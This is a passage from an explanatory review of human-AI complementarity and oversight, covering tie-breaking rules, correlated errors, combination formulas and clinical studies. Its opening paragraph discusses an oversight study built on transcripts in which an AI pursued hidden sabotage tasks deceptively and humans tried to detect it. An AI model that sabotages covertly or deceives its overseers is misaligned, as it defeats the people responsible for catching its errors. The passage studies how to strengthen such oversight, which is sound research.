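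On hidden sabotage, people with subtasks scored 71.7%, so splitting does not have to fail on deception as it did in the May study. Telling Gemini to relate each part to the overall question may have fixed the problem. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, and the reference answers are doubtful. According to Xu and colleagues, who used the same transcripts, a transcript counted as deceptive only if the AI in it had succeeded at its hidden task, so a person who spotted a failed attempt could be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript on which people seemed to have trusted the assisting AI's verdict of "suspicious" too much, but when they read it, they saw that the assisting AI had described a real data leak.

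The two studies also found different effects of assistance when the AI was wrong. In the May study, people shown two answers did slightly better on these questions than people working alone, while in the October study, people with assistance did much worse. One possible reason is that the May study used questions on which the AI had low confidence, and people working alone answered only 19.3% of the ones it got wrong correctly, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The AI that wrote the May suggestions was also allowed to search the web. Either difference could matter, and nobody has tested them separately.

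### What might preserve corrections

Besides evidence without a verdict, Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, one of the cognitive forcing methods described earlier. There is already some evidence against relying on this method. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI that the researchers made less and less reliable. Answering first did not improve performance. In the last round, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first.

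Shi and colleagues think that when AI systems surpass their overseers, assistance may have to produce evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify. In the conversation about eating disorders, for example, a useful subtask might have been to check whether the assistant's first reply depended on the user's gender. A rater could have done this by rereading one exchange, and would have seen the contradiction. Neither study compared subtasks chosen this way with the ones the AI wrote.

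## Combining separate human and AI judgements without checking either

In the October oversight study, people who had an AI's help corrected fewer of its mistakes than people who worked alone. One way to avoid this is to keep the two judgements separate and combine them by a rule. Two judges who make mistakes on different cases can do better together than either does alone, even if neither sees the other's answer. Google DeepMind's routing rule relied on this. It is the most serious objection to treating verifiability as a general condition for complementarity, because in principle it also applies to forecasts that nobody can verify.

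### A second person who breaks ties

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a rule for questions with two possible answers. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person answers independently and that answer is final.

Suppose people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The first person and the AI are both right on 60% of questions (0.75 × 0.80) and both wrong on 5%. They disagree on the other 35%, and the second person gets three quarters of those right. The team's accuracy is:

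**0.60 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.8625**

The majority vote is 6.25 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 11.25 points more accurate than one person alone, although nobody has checked any of the answers. Out of 100 questions, the two people on average correctly overrule the AI on 11.25 and wrongly overrule it on 5, a net gain of 6.25.

With the second person, 100 questions take 135 human judgements. That is about three extra judgements for each additional right answer compared with having one person answer everything, and nearly 22 compared with using the AI alone, which takes no human judgements. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would take about 238 judgements and be right 84.4% of the time.

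Suppose two people and an AI decide by majority vote, each person is right 75% of the time, and all three make mistakes independently. The vote is more accurate than both a single person and the AI alone only if the AI is right between 50% and 90% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, adding the two people lowers accuracy to about 92%, because they wrongly overrule the AI more often than they correct it.

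### When everyone makes the same mistakes

Assuming that people and the AI make mistakes independently is optimistic. For example, doctors and the AI may both mistake a harmless scar for a tumour. The table below assumes that everyone, including the AI, gets some of the same questions wrong, and that mistakes on the remaining questions are independent. Overall, people are still right 75% of the time and the AI 80%.

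| Questions that fool everyone | Team accuracy | Questions that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 35% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 22% |
| 15% | 82.8% | 14% |
| 20% | 79.7% | 5% |

In the last row, people get every question wrong that the AI gets wrong, so they can only lower the team's accuracy. But this team also has the fewest disagreements, which a manager could easily mistake for reliability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who reasons this way, treating agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation and so counting the same evidence twice.

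Mistakes that the two people share cause a different problem. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, they would side with the first in every disagreement with the AI, and the team would be right only 75% of the time.

### How evenly matched the judges must be

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much people's and AI systems' judgements overlap. They had 145 people and five image-recognition systems sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers retrained the systems to different degrees, so that some were worse than people and others better.

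In their model, a judge gives each category a score, and the true category tends to score higher than the others. How much higher, relative to the random noise in the scores, can be called the judge's sharpness. The noise in two judges' scores may be correlated. For example, a distorted boat that looks like a bear to the person may look like one to the AI too. If the person's sharpness is h, the AI's is m and the correlation is ρ, the best combination of the two has a sharpness of:

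**√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))**

Two judges who each have a sharpness of 1 have a combined sharpness of 1.41 if their noise is uncorrelated, 1.20 if the correlation is 0.4 and 1.08 if it is 0.7. A gap in skill also shrinks the gain. If the person is half as sharp as the AI and the correlation is 0.5, the combination is exactly as sharp as the AI alone.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a machine's, about 0.7 between two people's, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines'. A person therefore gains more from combining judgements with an equally good machine than with another person, and can sometimes gain even from a somewhat worse machine.

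Their definition of complementarity is stricter than usual because the mixed pair must beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They found that it did so only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. With correlations close to the measured ones, the formula requires the machine to be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as sharp as the person.

Complementarity by the usual definition looks easy if whoever combines the answers knows how sharp both judges are and how strongly they are correlated, because only then does the formula guarantee that a pair is at least as sharp as its better member. Steyvers and colleagues estimated these quantities from images with known answers. Their model also used each judge's confidence and corrected for habitual mistakes, which raised the average accuracy of mixed pairs on the most distorted images from 63.6% to 74.8%. The tie-breaking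 rule uses none of this information, so it is simpler but can do worse than the AI alone.

### Tiebreakers compared with people who saw the advice

Berger and colleagues tested the tie-breaking rule on ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI advice.

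The rule was more accurate than people given AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the interval for the difference includes zero. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations, in 16 versions altogether. Berger and colleagues count 11 wins for the rule, two ties and three losses. But the interval excludes zero for only four of the wins, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three of those four wins involved people judging whether hotel reviews were fake, who had seen highlights or examples but not the AI's verdict. The fourth involved dermatologists, who did see the AI's diagnosis.

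All three losses were also on the hotel reviews, against people who had seen the AI's verdict. People working alone judged 51% of these reviews correctly and the AI 87%, so the tiebreakers were almost guessing. If mistakes were independent, the rule would be right about 70% of the time at those accuracies.

To see why the rule usually did better than advice, Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

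| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advice | 34% | 20% |
| Tiebreakers | 71% | 53% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers. Tiebreakers sided with the AI much more often, whether it was right or wrong. In both groups, the odds of siding with the AI were about twice as high when it was right, so the tiebreakers were hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The rule did better mainly because it led to the AI's answer more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

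The rule raised q1 in the earlier formula by about 10 points and lowered q0 by about 12 compared with advice. It lowered q0 by 17 points compared with people working alone. This would make it a poor choice for oversight, because nobody looks at a case again when the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

The rule can also do better than advised people without achieving complementarity. It beat the AI alone only where advised people had already done so, as on the beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Elsewhere it came closer to the AI's performance than advised people had, but didn't exceed it. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the rule beat a majority vote of three people in all six datasets and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it did worse than the AI alone in all six. Three of these datasets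 concerned rearrest or world events, so they offer no evidence that tie-breaking produces complementarity on forecasts.

Teams do better with more accurate tiebreakers. When people from the least accurate third had a tiebreaker from the most accurate third, the team was 17 points more accurate than the same people with AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, it was about one point less accurate. An organisation could therefore use its experts only to settle disagreements.

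### What complementarity requires

Campagner and colleagues prove that a team that accepts every answer on which the person and the AI agree will outperform both exactly when it meets two requirements. It must be right more often than wrong when it sides with the person against the AI, and also when it sides with the AI against the person. The team in the worked example meets both. It sides with the first person correctly on 11.25 questions and wrongly on 5, and with the AI correctly on 15 and wrongly on 3.75. A team can correct errors in this sense without anyone knowing which answer is wrong.

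Campagner and colleagues also examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Three showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

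Their counts suggest a different explanation, which is that clinicians in those four studies overruled the AI too often, much as the advised people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did. Clinicians who were initially right switched to wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time, while those who were initially wrong kept their answer despite right advice 59% to 84% of the time.

A team can still make such mistakes if it follows whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this rule can fail even when both judges' confidence is perfectly accurate, so that each is right on 90% of the answers they are 90% sure of. The table gives an example with 100 yes-or-no questions.

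| Questions | Person | AI | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% sure, right | 90% sure, right | right |
| 25 | 60% sure, right | 60% sure, right | right |
| 20 | 60% sure, wrong | 60% sure, wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 90% sure, wrong | 60% sure, right | wrong |
| 5 | 60% sure, right | 90% sure, wrong | wrong |

The person and the AI each answer 75 questions correctly, but following whichever is more confident gives only 70 correct answers. According to the theorem, every fixed rule that uses only the two judges' confidence does worse than the less accurate judge in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

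The exception is a judge who is completely certain and whose confidence is accurate. Such a judge is never wrong, so it is always safe to let them overrule the other. Someone who has verified an answer, for example by adding up the four numbers in the earlier puzzle, is in this position. Peng and colleagues argue that without certainty, a guarantee requires either independent judgements or data on how the two judges' answers relate to each other and to the truth.

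Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker who lacks such data, has their own forecast, and knows only that the AI's forecasts are at least slightly informative. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the AI's forecast a small weight is guaranteed to improve the result on average. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is known to be accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the correlation. In data from forecasting and social science, people's and language models' errors were positively correlated. Instructing a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

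### What a good record is evidence of

A patient usually cannot verify a diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor, an AI or both. Ferrario and colleagues ask what could justify the patient in accepting it. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A record of a doctor and an AI repeatedly doing better together than either does alone is evidence that their way of working together is reliable.

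A record of complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. A doctor who always deferred to a perfect AI would be part of a reliable process, even though the two could not outperform the AI alone. Two poor performers can achieve complementarity and may still be unreliable together. A record can also go out of date when developers update the AI or the mix of patients changes. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also look for proper validation, trained users and continued monitoring.

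They also subtract the cost of working together from the gain, using a rate that each institution has to set. By that standard, the tie-breaking team in the worked example is preferable to the AI alone only if one more right answer is worth about 22 human judgements. A hospital might well accept that trade-off for a cancer diagnosis, but a company sorting product reviews probably would not.

### Does this refute Fok and Weld?

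Fok and Weld could reply that their claim is about a person who decides after seeing an AI's recommendation and explanation. A tiebreaker sees neither, so tie-breaking is a form of hybridization. Its successes therefore do not show that an uncheckable explanation can help anyone.

That reply supports their claim about explanations, but not the broader claim that people and AI together outperform either one alone mainly where the person can check the AI's answer. The mixed pairs in Steyvers and colleagues' study clearly contradict the idea that someone has to check the answer. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the answer has to be checkable, because a person who can recognise a boat in a distorted photograph can probably also tell whether the label "boat" is right.

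Someone still has to verify that a combination works. They need a set of cases with known answers to learn whether the AI is so much better that adding human judgements makes the result worse, or whether both tend to make the same mistakes. A lender can eventually get such a set by waiting to see who repays. In sepsis treatment, nobody learns what another drug would have done, so even a long record may not show whether combining the two judgements helps.
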